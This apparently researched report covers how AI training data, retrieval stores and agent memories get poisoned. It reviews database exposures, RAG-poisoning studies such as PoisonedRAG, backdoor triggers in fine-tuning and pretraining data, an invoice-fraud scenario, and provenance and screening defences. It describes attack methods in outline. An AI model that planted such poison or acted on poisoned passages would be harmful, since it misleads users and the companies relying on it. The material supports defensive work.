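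One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages, secret keys and details of internal systems. Wiz reports that the database ran any command a visitor typed into a browser page and allowed "full control over database operations". Full control normally includes changing and deleting records, but the researchers say they ran no intrusive commands beyond listing what was there.

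DeepSeek "promptly" closed the database when Wiz reported it, but Wiz doesn't give a time or say how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it. The oldest log entries dated from January 6, which may be when the exposure began or only when the logs started.

There is no public evidence that anyone altered the data. Altering it might not have affected a model, because the data were operating logs and Wiz doesn't report that DeepSeek trained on them. The secret keys were probably more dangerous, since they might have given attackers access to other systems.

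### Chat logs and private photos

More recent exposures involved more data, but the people who found them published less about write access. 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that gives customers access to many companies' models, left a storage container open to the public. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* counted 17.6 million files, nearly 23 terabytes in all. Most of the data was images, video and audio, but the container also held more than 144,000 chat logs. Cybernews' researchers found it on August 2, 2026, told the company on August 11 and saw that it was closed on September 8, so it was open for at least five weeks. They have no evidence that anyone malicious downloaded the files, and they don't say whether outsiders could have changed them.

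An Android app called Video AI Art Generator & Maker, apparently made by the Turkish company Codeway, exposed 8.27 million media files, according to TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor exposes nearly two million user*. About 2 million of them were users' own photos and videos. Another Codeway app, Chat & Ask AI, exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. 404 Media reports that the app's database admitted only "authenticated" users, but anyone could easily become one. Neither report describes any altered data.

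Leaked conversations can still help attackers poison data. Some of 302.ai's logs came from a company's customer support chatbot. An attacker who wanted to plant false documents for such a chatbot could use the logs to learn what customers ask and how they word it.

### Apps built with AI coding tools

People who can't program can now describe an app to an AI tool such as Lovable, which writes the code and usually stores the app's data with a company called Supabase. Each app's web page contains a public key to its database. This is safe if the developer has set up row-level security, a set of rules for which rows each visitor may read or change. Without those rules, anyone with the key can access the whole database. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* explains that Supabase switched on this protection by default for tables created by hand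 in its visual editor, but not for tables created by a program, as AI coding tools do.

Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that the German security firm Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable apps in Common Crawl. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 (71%) returned database records without a login. That figure overstates the leaks because many apps hold records meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu. Email addresses were readable on 7,403 of the Supabase apps (21%). One database contained more than 1,000 passport records.

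The security company UpGuard checked about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases with readable tables, or about 5 per 100 domains. More than half of these databases contained personal data. The rate isn't directly comparable with Crissy Field's 71%, because UpGuard started from a much broader list and looked for a table of users, while Crissy Field counted records of any kind. Origo also reports UpGuard's caution that not all of these databases belonged to apps built with AI.

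Supabase's security chief said its projects are "secure by default" and that customers control their own settings, according to Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026). Lovable said the problem was known and affected Supabase users across the industry.

Both scans covered application data, such as customers, orders and messages, not training sets. Crissy Field sent only read requests, so its scan doesn't show how many databases outsiders could change. Symbiotic Security, which sells security tools, scanned 1,072 AI-built apps and reports that 172 (16%) let anyone change records without a login, while only 39 (4%) had tables that anyone could read in full. A database can accept a request to change records without changing any, so 172 may be too high. If the figures are roughly right, a check for leaks would miss many of the databases that an intruder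 could alter. Those databases would become a poisoning risk if their developers later added an assistant that searched the records, or fine-tuned a model on them.

### Stores that outsiders could change

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and read each other's posts. Its founder had an AI tool write all the code, and its Supabase database had no row-level security. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz researchers contacted the founder on January 31, 2026, and Moltbook blocked outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables less than two hours later. Anyone could still edit posts, which the researchers confirmed by replacing the text of a live post with a test message. Moltbook blocked outside editing 13 minutes after the researchers discovered the problem.

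The researchers' test is the only known alteration, but Wiz considers the exposure a reason to doubt all of the site's posts and votes from that period. Thousands of agents took those posts as input, so an attacker could have changed that input without touching the agents' models.

A 2023 case involved image-recognition models that Microsoft's AI researchers had published with a download link to the company's cloud storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the entire storage account, including backups of two employees' computers, and let anyone overwrite or delete the files. An attacker could have replaced the models that other researchers were downloading. The model files were in the pickle format, so a replacement could have carried malware as well as a backdoor.

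Wiz says that attackers could have changed the models, but doesn't claim that any did. The link had been public since July 2020, and Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz reported it in June 2023. Microsoft said that the leak exposed no customer data, according to Fortune (2023), but that doesn't settle whether anyone changed the models. Finding out could have been difficult, because Microsoft's cloud service keeps usage figures for 93 days by default and keeps more detailed logs only if the owner has switched them on.

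Later in 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched public code for Hugging Face access tokens left there by mistake. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports 1,681 working tokens for the accounts of 723 organisations. Some of the tokens gave write access to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. That access was the most direct route to other people's training data in any of these cases. To prove a token worked, the researchers created a new model repository called "test" in the account where Meta publishes its Llama models. Lanyado reports no changes to existing models or datasets, and many of the owners cancelled their tokens the same day.

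The evidence about Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant, is weaker. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026), the security startup CodeWall claims that its AI agent gained read and write access to Lilli's entire production database within two hours. The agent got in through a flaw in one of 22 entry points that didn't require a login. The database contained Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how it answers. CodeWall points out that an attacker could have rewritten them and so changed the advice McKinsey's consultants received, but doesn't say that it rewrote any. It also found 3.68 million indexed passages of McKinsey's research, which it describes as readable.

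McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the vulnerability within hours, and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that CodeWall or anyone else unauthorised had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention the prompts. A person close to the firm said the files whose names CodeWall had listed were stored separately and "never at risk", according to FT中文网's *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

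The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) finds the vulnerability credible but its extent unproven, because CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence and didn't distinguish what its agent could reach from what it opened. The commentary also disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", because whether it does depends on what the database records. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from a dramatic account.

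UpGuard warned in 2024 that intruders could change training data in exposed stores, according to Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024). The only confirmed changes in these cases were the researchers' tests, though a criminal would not have disclosed any others.

### How a planted document becomes an answer

A system with a retrieval store first indexes its documents. It splits them into passages, and a program called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the encoder converts that too, and the system scores each passage by how closely it matches. A common score is the cosine similarity,

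similarity = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|)

where q is the question's list of numbers and t is the passage's. The system then gives the few highest-scoring passages to the language model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

This example uses two numbers per text, though real encoders use hundreds or more. An employee asks a company's assistant how large an invoice they may approve alone, and the encoder turns the question into (0.8, 0.6). A passage from the finance manual, which also covers travel and purchasing, becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the canteen menu becomes (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the manual passage's similarity to the question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the menu's is 0. A planted passage only about invoice approval might become (0.8, 0.6) and score 1.00, which would rank it above the genuine manual passage.

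*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The system has to retrieve the planted text, and the text has to lead the model to the false answer. These can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but doesn't answer it. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

The attacker could add texts to the store but couldn't read it or query the language model. When the attacker planted five texts per targeted question in stores holding millions, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to about 90% of those questions. The rate was 97% on one public question set, whose store held 2,681,468 genuine texts. Five other attack methods, including planted instructions, stayed below 70% on the same set.

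The planted texts for each question made up only 0.0002% of that store. The small share matters little because a planted text only has to outrank the passages closest to the question. If the system retrieves five passages and all five are planted, the model receives none of the correct information. But each set of texts targets one question, so corrupting the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions would take about 5,000 texts.

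Zou and colleagues include company insiders among the possible attackers. An insider could have an easier task than the attackers in these tests, because a company's data store might contain only one genuine passage on a subject.

### Tests under realistic conditions

*Confundo* (2026) objects that earlier researchers often tested their attacks on very short documents. Real systems split longer documents into passages, which can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part with the false claim. The paper reports that earlier attacks worked only when documents weren't split. It also presents a new attack that still works after splitting, so splitting isn't a dependable defence.

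Adding keyword search to a system that retrieves documents with an encoder can make planted documents harder to retrieve. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack on a system that used an encoder alone, with planted documents tuned to match the encoder's numerical representations. The system retrieved the planted documents together in 38% of 50 trials. When keyword search was added, the rate fell to 0%. With no successes in 50 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, and an attacker who knew about the keyword search might adapt to it.

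The results also depended on the document collection. In a collection of technical questions and answers, the attack succeeded overall in 11.1% of trials. In a Wikipedia collection, the system retrieved the planted documents every time, but they were never well hidden. On 156,000 documents from a network security company, attacks built for other collections failed completely, while attacks adapted to that collection always ranked first or second in the search results. An attacker who can read a store as well as write to it therefore has an advantage, because they can see what the planted documents have to compete with.

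*Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which planted texts also worked against more advanced retrieval systems, but systems built on Anthropic's Claude were markedly more resistant. That resistance may not extend to a company's internal rules, because a model's training can cover who runs OpenAI but not how large an invoice an employee may approve.

A planted document can mislead an AI assistant without containing the false answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tests passages that mislead only in combination with genuine evidence. Suppose a company's real approval limit is $5,000 per invoice, and someone adds a note explaining that limits in the finance manual apply to each line of an invoice. The note gives no amount, so a reviewer who compares amounts would pass it. But the assistant could combine it with the genuine limit and tell an employee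 to approve a ten-line invoice for $40,000.

Other attacks try to stop the system from answering. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes earlier work on "blocker" documents, which make a model decline a particular question. A defence can also make a model decline questions, and a low attack success rate can hide this. If a defence cuts the attacker's answers from 90 in 100 to 10, but the model declines 60 of the other 90 questions, users get only 30 correct answers. *Prevented is Not Protected* therefore keeps four matched answers to each question, so that researchers can see whether a defence introduced new errors or made answers from clean documents worse.

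### The stored memory of AI agents

Some AI agents save notes from one task in a retrieval store and search them during later tasks. An outsider may not need access to the store to poison it, because text from a web page or message that the agent reads can end up in its notes. A brief exposure could then have a lasting effect. For example, if the agent saves a false bank account number for a supplier from a web page, the number stays in its notes even after the page is corrected.

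Even a rare exposure adds up. If an agent has a 1% chance of meeting a false claim in each task, saves it whenever it does and never corrects its notes, the chance that the claim is in its memory after n tasks is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an agent saves everything it reads and has a 1% chance of meeting a planted claim in each task, the chance that the claim is in its memory after 100 tasks is 63%. An agent without memory would have only a 1% chance of meeting the claim in its next task. Real agents don't save everything they read, so the figure should be lower, but it still rises with use unless someone checks or deletes old notes.

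When users share an agent's memory, one user's false statement can influence the answers that another user gets. Keeping a separate memory per user prevents this, but the agent then has to learn useful facts again for each user.

An agent that retrieves a false note can also act on it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue that defences designed for models that only produce text don't fully carry over to models that retrieve data and use tools. *Architecture Matters* found no earlier evaluations of poisoning attacks on agentic systems, although Zou and colleagues had included one agent in their tests. Results from simple question-answering systems are therefore an uncertain guide to how often agents would be misled.

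### From a shared folder to a paid invoice

Suppose the assistant in the invoice example searches a shared folder that all 4,000 employees can edit. The real limit for approving an invoice alone is still $5,000. A former contractor wants the company to pay a fake invoice for $40,000. The table lists each step of the attempt, from the folder to the payment, and a control that would have stopped it at that step.

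| What happens | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The contractor leaves, but their account still works | The company cancels accounts on the day people leave |
| The contractor adds a document that gives the limit as $50,000 | Only the finance team can edit the folder |
| The system indexes the document overnight | The folder's owner approves each new document before indexing |
| An employee asks about the limit, and the planted passage ranks above the manual | The system searches only the official manual for questions about policy |
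| The assistant reads both passages and answers "$50,000" | The system warns the employee when retrieved passages disagree |
| The employee approves the invoice, and the company pays it | The payment system requires a second approval above $5,000, whatever the assistant says |

The model works correctly, since it accurately reports the contents of a document the company gave it. The contractor needs no technical skill because the company never revoked their write access.

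The six controls aren't independent. If they were, and each stopped 70% of such attempts, fewer than one in 1,000 would get past all six. But an attacker who steals the finance manager's account has a working login and can edit the folder, approve new documents and change the official manual to match, so no disagreement triggers a warning. The first five controls then fail together, leaving only the second approval in the payment system.

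## Tracking where data came from and whether it has changed

In the invoice example, the finance team can spot the contractor's false document only if it has a trustworthy record of what the folder should contain. Training data needs the same kind of record. Several tools can supply parts of it, but they don't all prove the same thing.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Comparing hashes shows whether a file has changed. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code called a hash. Changing one pixel or comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A company can store the hash of a training file, compute it again before a training run and compare the two.

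A single hash can also cover a whole dataset. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual method, a Merkle tree. A program hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. A change to any document changes that final hash. To prove that a document was in the dataset, someone has to supply its hash and one more for each level of the tree. For the 408 million images in LAION-400M, that would be 29 extra hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

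An intruder who can change a file can often change a hash stored next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem because the signer uses a private key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code but can't produce one. A valid signature shows whose key was used to sign the file, but not who used it. The attacker who released the malicious version of LiteLLM in October used two engineers' stolen tokens, and a stolen signing key would be just as useful to an attacker. The NSA guidance recommends signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

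Signatures on separate files don't show the order of changes, or whether someone has removed a version. An append-only log does, because each entry contains a hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone alters entry 40 of 100, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, so the owner has to keep a copy of the newest hash somewhere else. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research, describes systems that store such a hash on a ledger shared between several parties. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs for web datasets, partly so that a hacked maintainer couldn't give different versions of a list to different users.

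A dataset's owner can use a permanent log and still meet a legal duty to delete, like the one LAION faced over abuse images. The owner deletes the image and keeps only its hash and a note of the deletion in the log.

### Tying a model to its data

A lineage record links a model to the exact data used to train it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, say it should contain the name, version and hash of each dataset, how the developer sampled from it, the training code and settings, the software and hardware, and the start and end times. The developer signs the record together with a hash of the finished model file, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

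Tan and colleagues say developers rarely do this. They propose a checkpoint that examines these records before a model or dataset enters a company's systems, then admits it, blocks it or holds it for review. They have not yet measured how well the checkpoint works.

An honest company can use its own lineage records to trace an attack, but a customer who doesn't trust the developer can't rely on them, because a dishonest developer can sign a false record. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes these records harder to falsify. At every training step, it records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model before and after. It reruns a random sample of steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change. An outsider can later check whether a particular document was in the training data. The researchers tested the system on models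 with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a run with a 2-billion-parameter model, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the disguised program that makes the records. The random checks also work better against large deceptions than small ones. If the system reruns each step with probability p, the chance that it misses all of k falsified steps is

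(1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, a developer who falsified 300 steps would have about a 5% chance of escaping the reruns, but one who falsified four would have a 96% chance. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, four fully poisoned batches were enough to backdoor Pythia. To catch a developer who falsified four steps 95% of the time through reruns alone, the system would have to repeat about 53% of the training.

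Some data, such as medical records, are too sensitive to show to a checker. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the data, that a model was trained on an approved dataset. The proof can't rule out poison that the dataset's approver missed.

Content credentials do a similar job for individual media files. They are signed notes inside a photo, video or recording that can list its creator, the tools used and any later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the technical standard. The NSA guidance recommends content credentials but cautions that they don't show whether the content is true. A missing credential also proves little, because most existing pictures never had one and anyone can make a copy without one by taking a screenshot.

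### A swapped photograph fails the check

Suppose a curator adds a dog breeder's photo of a Labrador to a list of pictures. The list gives the photo's web address, the caption "Labrador" and a hash of the file that begins 7c1e. Two years later the breeder stops paying for the domain, and a stranger buys it and puts a picture of a cat at the same address. When a user downloads the dataset, the download program computes the hash of the file it receives, which begins b940. The hashes don't match, so the program drops the picture instead of adding a cat captioned "Labrador" to the training data.

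A hash check works only if the curator hashed the photo before the stranger replaced it. A hash computed later would match the replacement. The hash also has to be of the image itself. LAION-5B came with hashes of the web addresses and captions, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these give no protection against a swapped image.

The downloader also has to perform the check. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had image hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one could verify them.

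After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes of the images to their lists. LAION has since withdrawn its four lists. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought. But three large datasets released after they first published their findings had no hashes.

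### The cost of an exact match

Hash checks also reject harmless changes. Websites often resize or crop pictures, save them in another format or replace them with sharper versions, any of which alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC3M, for which they had copies of the images from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original image addresses, 2.9 million still returned an image in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those images matched their original hash.

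A user who enforced the check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, and keep a third of the original dataset. Nearly all of the discarded images were probably harmless, since the researchers had found no sign of an attack on CC3M. Domains that had expired by August 2022 hosted about 34,000 of the dataset's images, so the check would discard roughly 50 images for every one that an attacker could have taken over by buying an expired domain.

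CC3M was five years old by then, so a new list should lose far fewer images. A user can reduce the loss by downloading the images soon after a list's release and keeping the files. This also gives attackers less time to buy expired domains.

A check based on perceptual hashes, such as the PhotoDNA codes that Thiel used on LAION-5B, would accept a resized photo. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

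The NSA guidance suggests that curators regularly download the data on their own lists again and inspect anything that has changed. They could then publish new hashes for the harmless images. At five seconds per image, checking the 1.8 million changed images in CC3M by eye would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

### Randomising or delaying snapshots

Hashes don't protect against false edits in Wikipedia snapshots, because the official file already contains them. Carlini and colleagues instead propose two changes to the timing of snapshots.

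The first is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker could then no longer predict when the program would reach a given article, and would have to keep the false edit in place throughout the snapshot. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism. If the snapshot took 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would be in place for about a tenth of that time, so roughly 90% of the attacked articles would escape:

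1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The second is to copy each article, wait, and then apply any corrections trusted moderators have made since. Volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would leave about 10% of them. The corrections have to come from trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

Neither change would stop an attacker who used many accounts to restore a deleted edit, or who chose a rarely visited article or a language with few moderators. The researchers sent their proposals to Wikipedia but don't report that it adopted either one. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so even without these changes, a developer could download a snapshot, wait a few days and remove any text that volunteers have since deleted as vandalism.

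### How well public datasets are documented

Tracing a dataset requires knowing what it was made from, and publishers often don't say. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the licences listed on Hugging Face, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the original licence, often a more permissive one.

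By going back to the original sources, Mahari and colleagues reduced the share of unspecified licences from 72% to 30%. Much of the missing information had therefore existed but was lost as people copied and repackaged the data. A licence doesn't show whether data is poisoned, but it is a simple fact that the original author usually states. Details that matter more for security, such as who wrote each example, probably get lost even more easily.

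Later audits also looked at models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data in their metadata, the structured description that programs can read. Publishers write these descriptions themselves, and the datasets they name can't always be traced. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected 12,514 dataset names from model descriptions and couldn't match 2,321 (19%) to a dataset on the site.

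They also found that when a dataset came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. When a model had both, only 6% of the applications that used it kept the notice.

Most models on Hugging Face have few users, so the 7.1% figure could make the situation look worse than it is for the models people choose. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads instead. Models whose developers had disclosed training data that others could obtain made up 39% of downloads in 2025, down from 79.3% in 2022.

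### Shared standards

Several groups are trying to make this information uniform enough for software to check. The most widely used format is probably Croissant, a machine-readable dataset card from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions, including ones on Hugging Face and Kaggle. Version 1.1, released in February 2026, can record the source of each file or individual record, the steps used to process it, and the person or program responsible. The 700,000 figure doesn't show how many publishers have filled in these new fields.

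The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a provenance standard in July 2024. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 of its members wrote it, including Pfizer, Mastercard and Walmart. The standards organisation OASIS then took over the standard, with backing from companies including IBM and Microsoft. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) shows that the new version was still a draft in May 2026, with public comments due by June 12. An international standard on data provenance, ISO/IEC 5181, had reached its final draft by July, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

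Software companies already use bills of materials, which list every component in a program, so that customers can check whether they are affected when a component turns out to be dangerous. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum contents for AI bills of materials. The list has seven groups of entries, including one for datasets and one for models. The entries include a hash of each model and a signature from whoever wrote the bill. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries published the list jointly, but using it is voluntary.

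A customer can verify a hash or a signature, but most other entries in these formats are the publisher's own statements. A publisher can fill in every field of a dataset card correctly without knowing that one of its contributors was dishonest.

### What these records can't stop

Provenance shows that data match what the source supplied, but not whether the source was honest. If a comment was false when the crawler collected it, its hash will still match at every later stage. The table applies this distinction to types of attack that researchers have tested or that open systems have made possible.

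| Attack | Would the checks stop it? | What good records would still show |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger buys an expired domain and swaps its images | Yes, if the curator hashed the originals in time | Which domain the rejected images came from |
| An intruder replaces a model in its publisher's storage | Yes, if the publisher signed the original and users check | When the file changed |
| Someone times a false Wikipedia edit to a snapshot | Hashes wouldn't, but a delay usually would | The account and the time of the edit |
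| Someone posts a false comment before a crawler visits | No | The page and the date of the crawl |
| A contractor submits dishonest ratings | No | Every other rating from that contractor |
| A former contractor adds a document through an account that still works | No, because the login is valid | Every other document the account added |
| A publisher builds a backdoor into its own model | No, because the signature is genuine | Which later models are based on it |

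Checks on where data came from and whether it has changed work best against people who alter data after an honest owner has approved it, but do little against people who supply bad data in the first place. Many of the cheapest attacks involve supplying bad data.

Ordinary web crawls are the hardest case. The NSA guidance points out that they have no original, approved version to compare with. Like Carlini and colleagues, it suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. This may work against someone who owns a few domains, but the Pravda network republishes the same articles across more than 100 domains. A developer who applied the rule to text would have to work out which sites were independent, and might throw out accurate information published by only one specialist site.

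### Using the records after an attack

Good records can save a lot of work after an attack, even one they couldn't prevent. Suppose a company has 20,000 fine-tuning examples from 50 contractors and has trained 12 models on successive versions of the dataset, then discovers that one contractor planted poisoned examples. Staff can see from the records that this contractor supplied 400 examples, all added in version 17 or later, and that three of the models were trained on those versions. They can remove the 400 examples, go back to version 16 for a clean copy, and retrain or repair only those three models.

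Without those records, staff would have to review all 20,000 examples and couldn't rule out any of the 12 models. They might also miss some poisoned examples, since an example can look harmless until staff know who wrote it.

The records have to show which contractor wrote each example, however. One signature on the whole dataset would show only that the company had approved it. The company also has to know who is behind each account. If the dishonest contractor had worked under five names, staff using the records would find only one-fifth of the poison until someone noticed that all five accounts were paid through the same bank.

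## Screening data before training

Because provenance records can't show whether a contributor was honest, developers also have to examine the data itself. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. Some remove suspicious examples before training, some limit the effect of poison during training, and others check the finished model for it.

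### What each check can detect

Format and range rules are the simplest check. A program rejects a record if a field is missing, a label isn't on the permitted list, or a number is impossible, such as a negative mileage. These rules catch many accidental errors. For example, if a supplier switches from miles to kilometres, a rule about monthly averages will catch the change because the figures jump by 61%. But the rules won't catch a contractor who reverses ratings, because the reversed ratings are still valid values.

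Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three automated systems for building image datasets, including one in which deduplication shrinks the pool of web images by 10% to 20%. Deduplication weakens attacks that rely on repetition. Carlini and colleagues planted 1,000 copies of one picture per target word, and deduplicating the downloaded images would have left one copy of each picture. Deduplication should also reduce a Pravda article published on dozens of domains to a single copy, although translations would survive. An attacker can evade deduplication by wording every document differently.

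Quality classifiers score how closely an example resembles good data. For its image lists, LAION used a model called CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its caption, and dropped the poor matches. A picture of a cat captioned "Labrador" would get a low score. LAION ran this check before publishing its lists, so users would have to run it again to catch a picture that someone swapped later. Quality scores also don't measure whether text is true. The DCLM filter discarded error-filled technical text and sound documentation at almost the same rate.

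Outlier detection uses the same kind of encoder as a retrieval store to turn examples into numbers, then searches for examples that lie far from the rest or form a small, tight group that might come from one source. This works only if the poison is unusual in a way the encoder picks up. Gupta and Passerone instead trained classifiers on the encoded versions of clean and poisoned images, and tested them on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack. The best was a support vector machine, the kind of classifier that Biggio and colleagues poisoned in 2012. A detector like this learns the attacks in its training data, so Gupta and Passerone suggest adding another detector for each new attack, though the first victims of that attack would not have one.

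Another language model can review the meaning of examples and catch harmful advice or answers that don't fit their questions. This check needs the most compute, since reviewing 100 million documents of 1,000 tokens each means processing 100 billion tokens. The reviewing model can miss false claims about subjects that its own training data barely covered, and a document might contain instructions aimed at it.

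Finally, a developer can compare new data with a trusted sample. A word that appears in 50 of 5,000 new fine-tuning examples but only one of 5,000 trusted ones is worth investigating. The comparison is much weaker for web text. A trigger in 250 of 100 million documents appears in 2.5 documents per million. A harmless word that rare has about an 8% chance of being absent from a trusted sample of a million documents, and the web contains many rare names and misspellings, so many harmless words would look suspicious too.

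### Attacks that simple screening stops

Simple checks work well against crude poison. Many backdoors use a rare word or a random string as the trigger, and *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can filter these out by perplexity. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments each contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, so a perplexity filter would probably have removed most of them.

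*Phantom Transfer* tested two ordinary filters on a standard backdoor with a trigger word. One compared word counts with a reference dataset. The other was a language model that read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and then removed every example that matched one. Both caught all the poisoned examples, although neither was given the trigger. The word-count filter flagged no clean examples in that dataset. The language model flagged 6% of the clean examples, but those were harmful even without the trigger. On a dataset with no poison, the two filters discarded 3.6% and 7.8% of the examples, a substantial loss for a developer with little data.

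Screening also catches known abuse images, many accidental errors, and poison that imitates a chat transcript. To avoid being caught, attackers have to write more natural text. Doing so weakened the planted opinions in Graf and colleagues' largest models, but it made the harmful commands in Hu and colleagues' study more durable.

### A good filter and 100 million documents

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It flags

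0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000 clean documents

Only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned, even though the filter is very accurate. Clean documents are so numerous that even a tiny error rate flags far more of them than there are poisoned documents.

The false alarms hardly matter if the developer deletes everything the filter flags. The dataset shrinks by 0.1%, and two or three poisoned documents remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models. The main risk is that the false alarms may be concentrated in one kind of text, such as text in a language with few web pages, and the developer could lose much of that text without noticing.

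A person reviewing the roughly 100,000 flagged documents at one minute each would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, and would read roughly 400 harmless documents for every poisoned one. The reviewer also couldn't tell from the number of flagged documents whether an attack took place. If false alarms occur independently, their number will typically vary by about 316 (the square root of 100,000) from one dataset of this size to another, more than the 248 flagged documents that the attack added.

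If a second filter had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would greatly shorten the list for a person to read, to about 245 poisoned and 100 clean documents. In practice, the two filters would probably flag many of the same odd but harmless documents, so the list would be longer than that.

Smaller datasets are much easier to review. With 100 poisoned examples among 5,140, the same filter would flag 99 poisoned examples and about five clean ones, and a person could read all the flagged examples in an afternoon.

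These figures all assume that the filter catches 99% of the poison, which is possible only if the poison looks different from the rest of the data. If the filter can't tell them apart, it flags 0.1% of each and will probably catch none of the 250 poisoned documents. The developer could make the filter stricter, but would have to discard half the dataset to catch half the poison.

### Poison that looks ordinary

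In their study of crowdsourced fine-tuning, Furukawa and Oprea planted examples that made a model leak more of other contributors' data, then tested filters on them. They used an easy case, a dataset of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 ordinary ones about maths. They ran three outlier detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on the requests, the answers, and both together. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2%. They also had a language model judge whether each example was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy.

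They scored each filter by its F1, calculated from precision (how much of what it flags is poisoned) and recall (how much of the poison it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1. One that picks 2% of this dataset at random scores about 0.02.

| Filter | Requests only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
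| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language model | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the ten setups found no poison, although the paper says "most" found none. The best setup, CVDD on the answers, caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples (its recall), and only 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision). The language model did no better than chance. The planted examples were sensible maths questions, so there was little reason to flag them.

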